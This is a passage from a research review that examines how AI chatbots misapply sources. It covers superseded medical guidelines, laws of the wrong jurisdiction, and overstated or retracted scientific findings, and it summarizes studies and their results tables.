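The WHO released the new edition on 29 March 2024, and the team questioned GPT-4 on 3 and 4 April, so the model's training data almost certainly didn't include it. They asked each question once without the guideline and once with the full text attached. Seven doctors judged whether the answers agreed with the 2024 edition. Agreement rose from 18 of 35 ratings (51%) without the text to 32 of 35 (91%) with it.

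OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, and newer models have probably seen the 2024 edition in training, so the same five cases would no longer show a difference between the two conditions. The design is still a good way to test models on a new guideline, because it uses only questions on which the editions differ, runs before a model can have learned the change, and varies only access to the text.

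It would need a finer scale, though. Siepmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 edition when it was given no guideline text, but their ratings record only agreement with the 2024 edition. Half of those ratings were positive even though the model could not have known the new advice. Some old advice also remains acceptable. Entecavir, for example, is an option for the fourth patient under both editions. Marking whether each answer matches the old edition, the new one, both or neither would show what the model had relied on.

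A much larger test of newer models supports the same conclusion. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Its editors had revised 283 of the US topics in that time, and 140 of the revisions substantively changed the clinical advice. The team generated 630 patient scenarios from these changes and used them to test seven of Google's Gemini models.

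On average, 70.9% of the answers followed the new advice when the models worked from memory. Web search raised this by 4.6 points, and giving the models the revised text raised it by 15.0. When given the superseded text, every model did worse than it had from memory. A model that searches an outdated index can therefore give worse medical advice than the same model without any documents.

Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. The grader matched doctors' ratings exactly in 89% of 200 general cases, but the update scenarios used an extended grading prompt.

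Even the right guideline can be out of date on one point. In a German-language example from *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026), a rheumatology chatbot relied on guidelines its developers had uploaded. It answered that no JAK inhibitor, a type of anti-inflammatory drug, was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. That matched the uploaded text, but regulators had since approved such drugs for the disease. Checking only for a newer edition would miss this error if the medical society had not yet published one.

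### Answer keys also go out of date

In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots on 12 cases of thyroid nodules and small thyroid cancers in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot each matched the guidelines in 8 cases the first time and 10 the second, while Gemini went from 5 to 6. Some of the changed answers moved away from the guidelines, and only some of the chatbots reflected a 2023 European guideline.

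Part of the answer key came from a 2015 American guideline that was still current in both rounds. Its successor appeared later in 2025, before the study was published. The scores are right for their dates, but 10 out of 12 does not show agreement with today's guidance.

Doctors also follow older practice. The study compared the chatbots' answers with a survey of 201 Greek endocrinologists. For a patient with a 7 mm tumour, 47% of the endocrinologists would have removed the whole thyroid, while most of the chatbots chose the guideline-based answer, which was to monitor the tumour.

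A more serious case appears in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, where Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that the lung cancer answers in MedGUIDE, an older benchmark, largely reflected outdated US guidance. After they trained a small model on current guidance, its accuracy on up-to-date lung cancer cases rose from 45% to 58%, but its score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions fell from 33% to 23%. They conclude that models lose marks on those questions for following current guidance.

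That explanation does not fit every model. GPT-5.4 scored 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85% on the same MedGUIDE questions, and both were among the best on the team's up-to-date cancer cases. Either these models can still reproduce the older guidance when a question requires it, or more of the old answer key remains valid than the team suggests.

### When an answer cites a guideline

In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) asked nine systems 130 questions about 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines, four times each, and requested sources with the answers. GPT-4o was the best model without documents, answering 60% correctly. A Llama model with web search reached 67%, and GPT-4o with the guidelines reached 87%.

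Masanneck and colleagues found outdated guidance in answers produced both with and without retrieval. One answer produced without retrieval referred to a 2010 protocol for determining brain death that no longer matches the Academy's guidance. Systems with retrieval sometimes merged old and new sources, or repeated an outdated passage about a dose. Masanneck and colleagues give these as examples and do not count how often such errors occurred.

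The grading of sources could not have counted outdated editions either, because a source was correct if its bibliographic details were accurate and it contained at least some helpful information. The 2010 protocol could therefore pass. The system with web search invented a source in only one of its 520 answers, yet a third of its answers were inaccurate or wrong. It is unknown how many of those relied on an old edition.

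Some newer studies come closer to grading whether answers cite the current edition of a guideline. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* (2026) compares the publication years of cited guidelines in a small test. GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited mostly guidelines from 2021 and 2022. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent ones but also invented a reference. The years alone do not show whether a newer edition had replaced any of these guidelines.

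In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026), reviewers judged ChatGPT's answers from 2024 and 2026 by the guideline of each period, which is a sound way to handle dates. They also graded the quality of the sources separately from whether they supported the claims. However, the study requested the references in a follow-up prompt, so the model may have looked for sources to fit an answer it had already given.

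Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026), in *SentryLine*, built an assistant that checks the guideline edition before it shows an answer. It searches the breast and prostate cancer guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which are updated on a rolling schedule. Separate checks compare the answer's claims with the retrieved passages and with the cited page. Another check looks for newer guidance that contradicts the answer. The system discards any warning from this check that doesn't quote the newer passage, which stops the model from relying on its own memory of how the guidelines changed.

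The team tested the assistant on 315 questions whose reference answers two clinicians had reviewed. Questions in one group include an outdated standard, the current recommendation and a plausible decoy. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers in that group when each of three models wrote the answers.

| System | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10.2 | 21.3 | 56.5 |
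| Keyword search | 42.6 | 62.0 | 50.9 |
| SentryLine | 44.4 | 50.9 | 59.3 |

SentryLine's advantage is small on questions about outdated standards, and with DeepSeek-R1 an ordinary keyword search did better. Gemini did almost as well without any documents. SentryLine's large gains came on other questions, such as those that require several steps of clinical reasoning. Kumar and colleagues attribute those gains partly to its handling of guideline changes, but the questions about outdated standards test that more directly.

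ASCO's own assistant got 13% of the same group fully correct. Its cautious design may explain part of the gap, since an answer that leaves something out cannot be fully correct. A language model graded each answer as a whole against the clinicians' version, so the results do not show how often either assistant cited a superseded edition.

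## Do answers apply the rules of the wrong place?

The same purchase can have different legal effects in different places. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. Under California law, the minor may be able to void it, and under German law, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. An answer that describes California law correctly can still mislead a family in Munich.

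### What makes a rule binding in one place

A statute applies within the territory of the legislature that passed it. In a federation, two legislatures can make laws for the same place. For example, the federal Fair Work Act applies to workers across Australia, while the Residential Tenancies Act 2010 applies only in the state of New South Wales. A tenant in Melbourne, which is in Victoria, needs a different tenancy law.

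For court decisions, rank matters as well. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, wrote formal rules for when an earlier case binds a later one. They define a jurisdiction as a set of courts with two relations: H, which records which court ranks above which, and B, which records whose decisions bind whom. For common law systems, such as that of England and Wales, they require

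H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I

where I pairs each court with itself. In words, a court binds every court below it, it may or may not bind itself, and it binds no other court.

An earlier decision then binds a new case if it meets four conditions:

1. It is relevant to the facts and came first.
2. Its court has binding authority over the court that hears the new case.
3. No court with the power to overrule it has validly done so.
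4. If it comes from the same court as the new case, that court did not decide it *per incuriam*, meaning in disregard of a precedent that bound it.

If binding decisions conflict, the one from the highest court prevails, and the latest one if they come from the same court.

In the main example, the High Court of England and Wales has to decide a new case, and six earlier cases are relevant. The table lists them from oldest to newest.

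| Case | Court | Winner | Does it bind the High Court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | No, case 3 overruled it |
| 2 | A court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Yes, but case 3 comes from a higher court |
| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Yes, and it prevails |
| 4 | High Court | Plaintiff | No, it disregarded case 3 |
| 5 | County Court | Defendant | No, County Courts do not bind |
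| 6 | County Court | Plaintiff | No, County Courts do not bind |

Four of the six decisions favour the plaintiff, but the defendant has to win. If the High Court had heard the case before case 3 was decided, only cases 1 and 2 would have bound it, and the plaintiff would have won. If the new case were before the Supreme Court, none of the six would bind it, because in this model that court is not bound by its own decisions. A ruling by Australia's highest court would not bind the High Court, whatever its date, because the two courts belong to separate hierarchies.

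An AI system that relied on case 1 would get the outcome wrong, even though the case is a real and relevant decision of the country's highest court. The model is purely theoretical, and someone has to specify which cases are relevant. But it shows that a case's name is not enough to decide whether the case applies. A checker also needs the court and date of both cases, and what later courts did.

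### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' legal knowledge varies by place. The researchers took 100 posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice and rewrote them as short scenarios without local terms. A quarter each were about housing, employment and family, and the rest were about crime and traffic. Each prompt set the scenario in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. In one scenario, a tenant is still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended and asks how long the landlord can keep it.

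The team asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ran popular chatbots in late 2024, to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. They sampled each answer ten times and kept the most frequent version, which left 900 answers. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. An error counted as minor if the summary was still accurate in most essential respects, as when a model cited a neighbouring subsection, and as major if it was worse than that.

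| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. In the other faulty answers, the law was real but the provision did not exist or the summary was wrong. Curran and colleagues did not count how often a model used the law of another place, so we can't tell how many of these were scope errors. Their definitions could also hide such cases, because the lawyers compared each summary with the provision it cited. An accurate summary of the California Civil Code could therefore be marked accurate in an answer for Sydney. If a model attributed a Californian deadline to a New South Wales statute, the lawyers would record a major error but not where the deadline came from. The Stanford audit of legal research tools doesn't count these cases separately either, because its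 category of inapplicable authority combines wrong jurisdictions with other mistakes.

The four laws that the models cited most often for each city all apply there. They account for 156 of 274 citations for Los Angeles, but only 107 of 271 for Sydney and 67 of 269 for London. The study does not list the other citations.

Error rates for Sydney also differ between federal and state law. Of the answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act, 39% contained errors, compared with all 32 answers that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act. Part of this gap comes from the topic, because housing had the highest error rate in all three cities. The most-cited laws for Los Angeles, the city with the fewest errors, are California state codes, so state law is not harder for models in itself. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more text about the laws of larger jurisdictions,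 which would explain both results.

They also found that models made fewer errors in answers they repeated word for word across the ten samples. Variation between answers is therefore a promising warning sign for errors in general, but it may not reveal that a model has applied the law of the wrong place, because a model that always falls back on American law would give very consistent answers.

### Matching each rule to its place

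Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether models assign a rule to the wrong place. Their 6,149 questions cover how the laws of China, California and Germany apply to the same facts. In the first task, the model must pick the right conclusion for one named place. In the second, it must pick the option that has the right conclusions for all three places. In the third, it must match a conclusion from a pool to each place. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of questions each got fully right.

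| Model | One place | Choosing a combination | Matching three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognize plausible rules but often fail to match them to the right legal system. The results for Claude, Qwen and Llama fit this conclusion. Judging by their scores for the individual places, when these models missed a matching question, they still got between one and two of the three places right on average.

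Confusion between legal systems doesn't explain the errors of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro well. When they missed a question, they usually got all three places wrong, whereas confusing two legal systems would leave the third one right. The team kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had all agreed on the answer, so it would also be odd if the successors of two of these models failed more than half of the matching questions through such confusion. A problem with the format of their answers seems more likely.

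On questions about one place, the four proprietary models in the table got at least 97.8% of the conclusions right, but their Citation F1 was only 46% to 61%. Citing a law from the wrong country lowers that score, but so does omitting a needed law or citing an unnecessary one from the right country.

### Which country's medical guidance do models follow?

Official medical advice also differs between countries. For a suspected stroke, US protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasize early MRI. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 cases in which a US imaging guideline conflicts with a French, British, Canadian or European one. They tested models from American, French and Chinese companies in spring 2025. The table shows how many of the 30 answers followed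 the guideline in the second column.

| Prompt | Guideline followed | OpenAI o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no guideline named | US | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| French, no guideline named | US | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| US guideline named | US | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Non-US guideline named | Non-US | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-US guideline named, with web search | Non-US | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Non-US guideline named, with its full text | Non-US | 27 | 24 | 26 |

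The first two rows are good evidence of an American default, because the raters compared each answer with both guidelines. The default hardly changed in French, although a doctor who writes in French is unlikely to work in the United States. Following the US guideline was not strictly an error, since the prompt didn't specify a country.

The fourth row is more worrying, because the prompt specified which guideline to apply and the model still failed in about two thirds of cases. Bazerbachi and colleagues see this as part of the same American bias, but they do not report how many of these failures followed the US guideline, so some may be plain mistakes. Attaching the full text nearly closed the gap. However, the tests with web search and attachments ran on the companies' public websites, while the others ran through programming interfaces, so the documents were not the only difference.

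The companies have since replaced these models. Google's MedGemma 1.5, a newer but much smaller medical model, also defaulted to the US guideline, following it in 19 of the 30 English cases and the other guideline in none.

*GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) tested six chatbots' advice on antibiotics in 24 cases. The baseline prompts named no country, and the team compared those answers with US guidelines. Other prompts set the same cases in Ireland, the United Kingdom or Norway. Depending on the chatbot, 29% to 100% of baseline answers referred to the correct US guideline, but only 0% to 13% of answers to the Norway prompts referred to the correct Norwegian one. All prompts were in English, which may have made the Norwegian guideline harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues take the results as a sign that the training data are mostly American, but they do not report which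 guidelines the chatbots cited instead of the Norwegian one.

Many studies compare answers with only one country's guideline, which can reveal disagreement but not where the conflicting advice came from. In *Comparing German medical guidelines with recommendations by large language models* (Gieser, Pudasaini and Müller, 2025), about 71% of ChatGPT's answers and 68% of Perplexity's agreed closely with a German guideline on a rare kidney disease in children. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) used a German guideline on hip replacement, and surgeons rated between 15 and 25 of each system's 26 answers good or excellent. The remaining answers in both studies may contain American advice, outdated German advice or simple errors, but neither study compared them with foreign guidelines.

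*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (2025) has the same limit. ChatGPT-4.5's advice on bowel cancer screening matched conventional practice best for Italy and worst for Romania. Language seemed to matter, unlike in the imaging study, because ChatGPT did equally well for the two countries when the questions were in Italian and Romanian.

### Questions that name no place

When a question names no place, the system can assume one, state the condition under which its answer holds, or ask the user. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. An answer that gives a general deadline of 30 days is unsupported because it names no jurisdiction, statute or forum. Refusing to answer avoids that error but does not help the tenant. The paper recommends explaining that deadlines and remedies depend on the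 jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

Few studies directly measure what systems do in this situation. In the most detailed, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models from American and Chinese developers 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. One condition added no instruction, and another told the model to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer used. The table gives percentages of answers for the seven models combined.

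| Rules used in the answer | English, no instruction | English, single answer | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 75 | 1 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 1 | 51 | 53 |
| One other place | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Several places | 46 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| General principles only | 25 | 8 | 35 | 43 |

Without an instruction to give a single answer, most English answers compared several places or stayed general, while about half of the Chinese answers assumed China. All seven models leaned towards the United States in English and towards China in Chinese, wherever their developers were based. Those defaults suit many users, but not a Mandarin speaker in Germany who needs German rules. Adding the instruction tripled the share of English answers based on US rules, so a developer who asks for short, direct answers may unintentionally make the problem worse.

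These figures do not show how often models assumed a place without saying so. An answer that opens with "In the United States" and one that mentions only the Internal Revenue Service both count as American, although only the first states its scope clearly. Wang and Suresh also had no separate category for answers that ask where the user lives. The prompts were topics rather than personal problems, which may have encouraged general overviews. A person with a real deadline might get a more specific answer that depends more heavily on an assumed place.

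*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, with and without web search, on real questions from chatbot users. Defaulting to an American perspective was among the four most common failures, which suggests that the problem is not limited to artificial prompts. Web search did not consistently improve the answers. However, a language model judged whether answers had this default, and only 247 of the 3,077 questions were about law.

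Asking the user which place they mean is the safest choice when the rule differs by place and the user can easily answer. It takes an extra message, and Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions could burden newcomers who don't know the local terms. If a system answers first, they recommend that it state the assumed place at the start. The tenant with the broken heating could then see that a deadline applied to California and ask again for Munich.

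## Are preliminary or withdrawn findings presented as settled?

An answer can cite a research paper that is current and relevant to the reader's country but still give it too much weight. The table shows four ways this error of standing happens.

The first two examples are shortened from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), and the last is from *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025). The example of a preprint, a paper released before peer review, is hypothetical.

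| Change | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sample to everyone | Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their BMI | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for youths with type 2 diabetes |
| One study to treatment advice | The vein procedure was safe and feasible in patients with no other surgical options | The vein procedure is a safe and effective treatment option for these patients |
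| Preprint to established knowledge | In a preprint, 40 patients on the drug recovered two days sooner than 40 others | The drug shortens recovery by two days |
| Retracted paper to current evidence | *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah (retracted in 2012, because the fossil was a forgery) | Yes, that is true |

### How summaries broaden a result

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts, half of them from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized full medical articles. A text had a "generalized" conclusion if it stated a result in at least one of three ways:

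- as a generic claim about a whole category, with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied;
- as advice about what to do.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts had one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

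| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio. Generalized conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the summaries, which is about four and a half times the share.

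Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested. With the simple request, it produced 40 generalized summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet they count only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly worse than the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 is also above the 0.025 threshold they had set for significance. Both models produced about twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts.

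Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of something more when they try not to, but they have not tested that explanation. If the instruction also led to longer summaries, length alone could have raised the count, because a single broad sentence makes a summary count as generalized.

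For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize research for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. University press offices might have done worse than these experts because they have more reason to exaggerate.

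All these counts depend heavily on verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for their four older models, and in every combination of model and prompt, as many summaries switched from past to present tense as introduced a generalized conclusion. New advice appeared in only 1 to 10 of every 200 summaries. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one type of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would notice the difference. The study is good evidence that models drop the wording that ties a result to its sample, but it does not show how often this misleads anyone.

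### Can models tell strong evidence from weak?

A model has to recognize the quality of the evidence to convey how well established a finding is. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this with questions from the abstracts of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews. For each abstract, GPT-4o wrote a question, an answer ("yes", "no" or "no evidence") and a label for the quality of the evidence. Wang and Chen checked 100 of these items by hand and found that 86 fully matched the abstract.

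Answering from memory, GPT-5 got 67.8% of the answers right but only 38.8% of the quality labels, which had five possible values. GPT-4o-mini got 60.3% and 32.1%.

GPT-5 did worst on the 1,054 questions where the review had found too little evidence to decide, answering "no evidence" to only 37% of them. Wang and Chen conclude that it tends to understate uncertainty. However, only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right, so it must have given that answer about 1,300 times, more often than the reviews did. GPT-5 seems to have expressed doubt often enough, but about the wrong questions. This may be just as bad for readers, who can learn little about the state of the research from the model's doubt.

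GPT-4o-mini did better at ranking recommendations from the American Heart Association, which grades the evidence for each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave recommendations backed by the best trials about 4.1 and those based on limited data or expert opinion between 3.6 and 3.8. The order is right, but a patient would hardly guess from these scores that one recommendation rested on several trials and another on expert opinion.

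Wang and Chen then gave the models extra text with the Cochrane questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Text supplied | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| The review's own abstract | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Three other abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| A random abstract | 58.1 | 65.1 |

GPT-5's scores with added text are estimates, because Wang and Chen retested it only on 500 questions it had missed. With the right abstract, it answered 79% of those correctly. The 93.2% estimate assumes that adding the abstract would not have made any correct answer wrong.

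These gains are in the answers, not in the quality labels. They show that a model can usually identify the verdict in an abstract, including the verdict that the evidence is insufficient. This experiment does not show whether the model would also tell the reader that a "yes" rests on weak trials.

### Treatments that a guideline panel held back

Clinical guideline panels decide when a finding is strong enough to change treatment. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) compared one panel's decisions with those of two models. In August 2025, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high a 2021 German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, and asked them to search the web and propose updates. The panel's drafts were confidential until the new edition came out in October, so the models could not copy them.

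The new edition contained 30 substantive changes. With half credit for partial matches, OpenAI's model predicted 40% of them and Gemini 36.7%. The models also proposed changes that the panel did not adopt:

- They expected newly described molecular subtypes to determine treatment. The panel used these subtypes only to classify the disease.
- They expected a newer drug combination to replace the standard chemotherapy, CHOP. The panel kept both as options.
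- They called for the immediate use of CAR-T cells, which are immune cells modified to attack the cancer, and of another type of immunotherapy. The panel reserved experimental treatments for trials.
- They described drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care, which is an error of place in a German guideline.

Gemini in particular often presented early-phase results as the standard of care. Knauer and colleagues checked the drafts against the studies and found that both models overstated modest effects, so the pattern reflects more than a difference in caution. Still, a proposal that a panel left out may be sound, since panels can be too cautious. The prompt also told the models to look for "practice-changing" data, which may have led them to treat too many results that way.

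This is also the closest evidence on preprints, since direct studies of how AI answers present them are hard to find. Conference abstracts, which are also preliminary, made up 4 of the 26 sources OpenAI's model cited and 6 of Gemini's 62. About a fifth of each model's sources were news reports. Knauer and colleagues did not match the overstated claims to types of source, so the preliminary sources may not be the cause.

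### Retracted papers in answers

The test that included the forged cheetah began with 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had raised other concerns. Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the research quality of each paper 30 times, based on its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average rating between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

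They then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Of its answers, 66% described the claim as at least partly true or consistent with research, 23% rejected it or described it as unsupported, and the rest were uncertain. A retraction does not prove a claim false, so some of the positive answers may be right. The answers were more cautious on some prominent health topics, and the model never endorsed three of the claims about COVID-19.

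These tests did not ask for sources. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached each one. A related test, covered in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), used questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, the magazine then put questions based on the same papers to four research tools. The table combines the results.

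| System | Retracted papers | Answers that used one | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, stem cells | 93 | 74 | 46 or 47 |
| Grok 3, stem cells | 93 | 69 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3, stem cells | 93 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o, imaging | 21 | 5 | 3 |
| Elicit, imaging | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Perplexity, imaging | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, imaging | 21 | 17 | 0 |
| Consensus, imaging | 21 | 18 | 0 |

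In the stem-cell test, naming the retracted paper was the right answer, so the second column does not count errors. The error was naming the paper without a warning, which ChatGPT did in more than a third of these answers and Grok in more than half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers.

Consensus later added retraction data from several sources to its search engine, and in August it cited only five of the 21 papers. Even so, no database lists every retraction, and publishers label them differently.

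In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to an ordinary literature search. Between June and September 2025, they asked nine free tools for an overview and for relevant articles on the topics of 15 retracted papers, without naming the papers. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases. ChatGPT 5 did so in 3, Claude, Perplexity and Consensus in 6 each, and SciSpace in 8.

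They also asked each tool to summarize each paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 got all five questions right for eight papers, more than any other tool. The three tools sold for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do this for any paper. The grading was strict, and an answer that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong.

Some tools flag retractions, at least well-known ones. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that Ai2 ScholarQA, several web-based "deep research" tools and one of Elicit's search modes all flagged a widely publicized retraction. This result covers only one paper, and ScholarQA gave no warnings in the imaging test.

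### Do models know about the retractions?

A model may omit a warning because it cannot identify a paper as retracted, or because the question does not prompt it to mention the retraction. To separate these explanations, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access directly whether papers had been retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, they identified between 12% and 18% as retracted. They almost never labelled non-retracted papers as retracted.

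According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. It included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions, and valid papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. This difference suggests that the chatbots partly judged papers by their author's reputation.

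Training data may be part of the cause. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts used for training, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them (*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, 2026). In a checked sample of those papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. A model trained on such a collection can learn a paper's findings without learning that the paper was retracted.

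*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this problem:

Retraction score = 1 − (number of retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (number of citations that support a claim, or 1 if there are none)

An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, would score 0.9. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction would not lower the score. Because retractions are rare, a system that ignored them might still score about 0.998 on ordinary questions. The score would separate good systems from bad ones only on questions chosen because a retracted paper seems to answer them, as in the stem-cell and imaging tests.

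The newest chatbot in any of these retraction tests is ChatGPT 5, so they do not show how well current ones do.

### When does leaving something out mislead?

An answer that repeated every limitation of a study would be useless to most readers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, and they consider broad statements legitimate when the evidence supports them. They did not check whether the claims they counted as overgeneralized were true. Many other studies may support some of these claims, but the answer should then cite those studies or a review of them, since a single paper cannot support the broader claim alone.

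An omission matters if restoring the missing detail would change what the reader does, such as which treatment they choose, whether they ask a doctor first, or whether they rely on the paper at all. A checker can test this by identifying the decision behind the question and then restoring the omitted details one at a time: who took part, how long the study lasted, what the treatment was compared with, how certain the result is, and whether the paper still stands.

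The coffee summary passes, because nobody would drink more or less coffee over the change from "did not" to "does not". The dulaglutide sentence fails for a parent who hopes the drug will also help a child lose weight, because the drug had no effect on BMI in the trial, and for a doctor planning years of treatment, because the trial lasted only 26 weeks. The model could have included both facts without exceeding the 18 words of its original sentence: "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide improved glycaemic control in youths with type 2 diabetes without changing their BMI."

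The test's result depends on the reader. A pupil writing a short essay on diabetes drugs loses little if the answer leaves out the length of the trial. A system seldom has information about who is asking, so its answers should include the details that would matter to a patient or a doctor, particularly when those details take only a few words.

Leaving out a retraction almost always fails the test, because few people would rely on a paper if they knew the journal had withdrawn it. The reason for the retraction affects what readers should do next. If the data were fabricated, they need other evidence. If the journal retracted the paper only because the same results had already appeared elsewhere, the finding may be sound, and they should cite the earlier paper.

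## Where do systems lose track of a source's scope, and what helps?

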